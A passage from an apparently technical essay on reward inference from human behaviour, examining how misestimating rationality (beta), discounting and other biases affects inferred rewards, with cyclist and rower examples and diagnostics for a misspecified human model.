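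We had to cap the advantage because the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the river, and this approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. Without a cap, even ordinary Boltzmann choice is not strongly log-concave. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail and give a simple navigation problem where it does. They report that small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and real human demonstrations.

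This bound is compatible with the theorem about discount factors because Hong and colleagues assume that unlimited correct data would determine a unique reward, which rules out shaping. If we know that the cyclist's first river leg is worth 0, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 leads us to value the second leg at 10.11 instead of 10. If we don't know the first leg's reward, the error can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate object to the assumption of a unique reward because most real problems violate it. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders.

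### Overestimating how reliable people are

In Skalse and Abate's theory, a wrong beta does no harm when everything else is right and data are unlimited. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), tested what happens with only a few observations. They used grid worlds where the reward depended on the squares' colours, and computed the posterior exactly over 1,000 candidate rewards. With few observations and a fixed set of candidates, the inferred reward can't simply be rescaled to compensate for a wrong beta.

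They estimated a simulated person's beta from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then collected five more on an unknown reward. To score the result, they planned for the average reward under the posterior and measured how much true reward the plan lost. When the feedback was very noisy, estimating beta worked about as well as using its true value and much better than assuming it was 1. Overestimating beta did more harm than underestimating it.

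To see why, suppose there are only two candidate rewards, one in which the river is better by 1 and one in which the road is better by 1. A single careless ride by road multiplies the odds in favor of the road by $e^{\hat\beta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed beta. That factor is 2.7 at a beta of 1, 55 at 4, and about 22,000 at 10.

A cyclist who prefers the river and has a true beta of 0.5 takes the road more often than the river in about 13 per cent of ten-ride records. If she takes the road six times and the river four times, the odds favour the wrong candidate by 2.7 to 1 under the correct beta and by almost 3,000 to 1 under a beta of 4. Assuming too low a beta leaves us less certain than we could be, but it doesn't turn a few mistakes into strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if the person never errs, the true reward remains a best-fitting one at any assumed beta.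 They therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate.

### Using beta to stand in for a bias

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases but still fitted a Boltzmann choice model. Estimating beta worked better than using the default value for people who discounted too steeply and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the probability of good outcomes. Even when it helped, the results were often much worse than those from the correct model of the bias.

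The estimated beta for steep discounters was similar whatever their reward function, so a value estimated from known rewards remained useful when the reward was unknown. The estimate varied much more between reward functions for optimists. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that no candidate reward could explain well.

But a stable beta and a close fit do not guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate. When the simulated people discounted by 0.1, beta was very stable and the fit was very close, yet the inferred rewards were worse than those from the correct model. Nearly every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally well, so it was hard to identify the true one from the data.

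In a small study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls slipped, which made demonstrating deliberately difficult. Estimating beta from four of the reward functions improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. With the default beta, it may keep requesting demonstrations that people can't give well. However, the method requires people to pursue an assigned reward, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals.

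### A known bias can help

A known bias can make a reward easier to infer. Suppose the cyclist's last river leg is worth either 10 or 20, and the road is worth 8. A perfect planner with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the river in both cases, so we can't infer the leg's value from her rides. An impatient cyclist who weights the next leg by 0.5 values the river at 5 or 10, so she takes the road in the first case and the river in the second. If we know about her impatience, we can infer the leg's value from one ride.

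Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations in *Human irrationality*. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time, such as the discount factor or the believed transition probabilities, and varied the strength of each bias. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner saw up to 30 steps, knew the exact bias and its strength, and computed the posterior. Its score was its average log loss on the true reward.

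Every type of bias except non-linear perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational demonstrator. With 30 steps, moderate optimism gave the best results. These results use the best strength for each bias, so they look somewhat better than those from a typical bias would. Many strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

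Treating a biased person as merely noisy was far more damaging. Chan and colleagues report that it could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In the cyclist example, suppose the last river leg is worth 10, and the road is worth either 8 or 12 with equal probability. The impatient cyclist takes the road five times, as she probably would in either case. Using the correct model with a beta of 1, we would lower the probability that the road is worth 8 from 50 to 44 per cent. If we instead assumed a discount factor of 0.9, we would lower it to 0.2 per cent, which is much less accurate than the prior if the road really is worth 8.

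A learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The experiments suggest that better models of people usually lead to better inferred rewards, but the theorems show that even a tiny error can ruin the inference. Both can be true because the theorems allow any reward on any transition, including −90 on one leg and 110 on the next, while the experiments used narrower sets of rewards. Chan and colleagues put rewards in only three states, each with four possible values, and Ghosal and colleagues assigned rewards to colours. Restrictions like these exclude most of the rewards that make small errors dangerous.

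The experiments are therefore most reassuring for someone who can justify a similar restriction. They are much less reassuring for someone who trains a large neural network to assign a reward to every state, because the network can also represent the extreme rewards. Training may favour moderate rewards, but that is a further assumption.

Skalse and Abate describe how to turn an assumption about which rewards are plausible into a guarantee. Suppose the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of being in some set, such as one containing only simple rewards, and the algorithm always chooses from that set when it can. If the error model is robust within the set, the inferred reward is close enough to the true one with at least 95 per cent probability. They extend the framework in their long paper on partial identifiability, and ask how accurate a model of people has to be before we can trust its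 inferences. Whether we can trust them depends as much on which rewards are allowed as on the size of the model's error.

Restricting the possible rewards doesn't remove the harm from large, systematic errors. In the cyclist example, the road could only be worth 8 or 12, and assuming the wrong discount factor still led us to infer the wrong value.

### Short records and long plans

Errors that look small from one step to the next can add up over a long plan. Suppose a demonstrator is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 100 steps later. If her discount factor is 0.99, the later reward is 2.7. A researcher who assumes 0.98 infers 7.5, although the two discount factors would lead to nearly the same choices about the next few steps.

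Long plans also weaken the usual way of choosing between models, which is to compare how probable each one makes the observed behaviour. Suppose a rower trains at dawn for 99 days and races on the hundredth. In one model, she enjoys training and has a 99 per cent probability of doing it every day, so the model is wrong only about the race. In another, she trains in order to race, which is correct, but the model is slightly wrong about how she organises her training and gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 94 per cent. Over the 100 days, the first model makes her behaviour 1.8 times as probable as the second does. The comparison favours the wrong explanation because the right one's small daily errors together outweigh the single large error about the race.

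If the record ends on day 99, the odds rise to about 170 to 1 in favour of the wrong explanation. Yet the two models make very different predictions. If the organisers offered her a place in the race without the training, the first model predicts that she would keep getting up at dawn.

Many large datasets contain short records from many people instead of long records from a few. If half the people in such a dataset are training, that half may be enthusiasts who train every day, or everyone may be following the same plan at different stages. Even a long record can leave out the purpose of an activity. A fitness app might record every training session but not the race. Adding more users would not help, because the race would be missing from their records too.

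### Warning signs

We rarely know the true reward, but we can look for signs that our error model is wrong. One sign is that the inferred reward changes with the environment. Suppose the impatient cyclist's last leg is worth 10, and we assume a discount factor of 0.9 when her real one is 0.5. If we know beta and the road's reward, and there are no other rewards along the river, we infer that the leg is worth 5.6 when it is one step away and 3.1 on a longer route where it is two steps away. The decline with delay suggests that our discount factor is wrong. We should compare only what the data can determine, since two correct estimates may differ by shaping. A beta that has to change from task to task is a similar sign, as the simulated optimists showed.

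Another sign is that the model predicts well in familiar conditions but badly elsewhere. To check this, the researcher should hold out whole environments, not just random trajectories. A model in which the rower enjoys training would predict another 20 ordinary mornings well but fail when she can enter the race without training. Even good transfer doesn't prove the model right, because a strong habit may persist in every environment we try, and the impossibility result shows that behaviour can't rule out a planner that reverses every reward.

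Finally, the model's residuals may be correlated within trajectories. The residual at a junction is 1 if the traveller took the scenic road, or 0 if she didn't, minus the predicted probability that she would. If the model is right and people make only step errors, the residuals should be uncorrelated from one junction to the next. In populations X and Y, the correlation between two junctions is 0.14, and about 200 trajectories would place it two standard errors above zero. A positive correlation suggests a lasting taste, a lasting error or an unrecorded event such as a road closure. But a town where every cyclist fears the same flood would pass this check, because the fitted reward would include a preference for the road.
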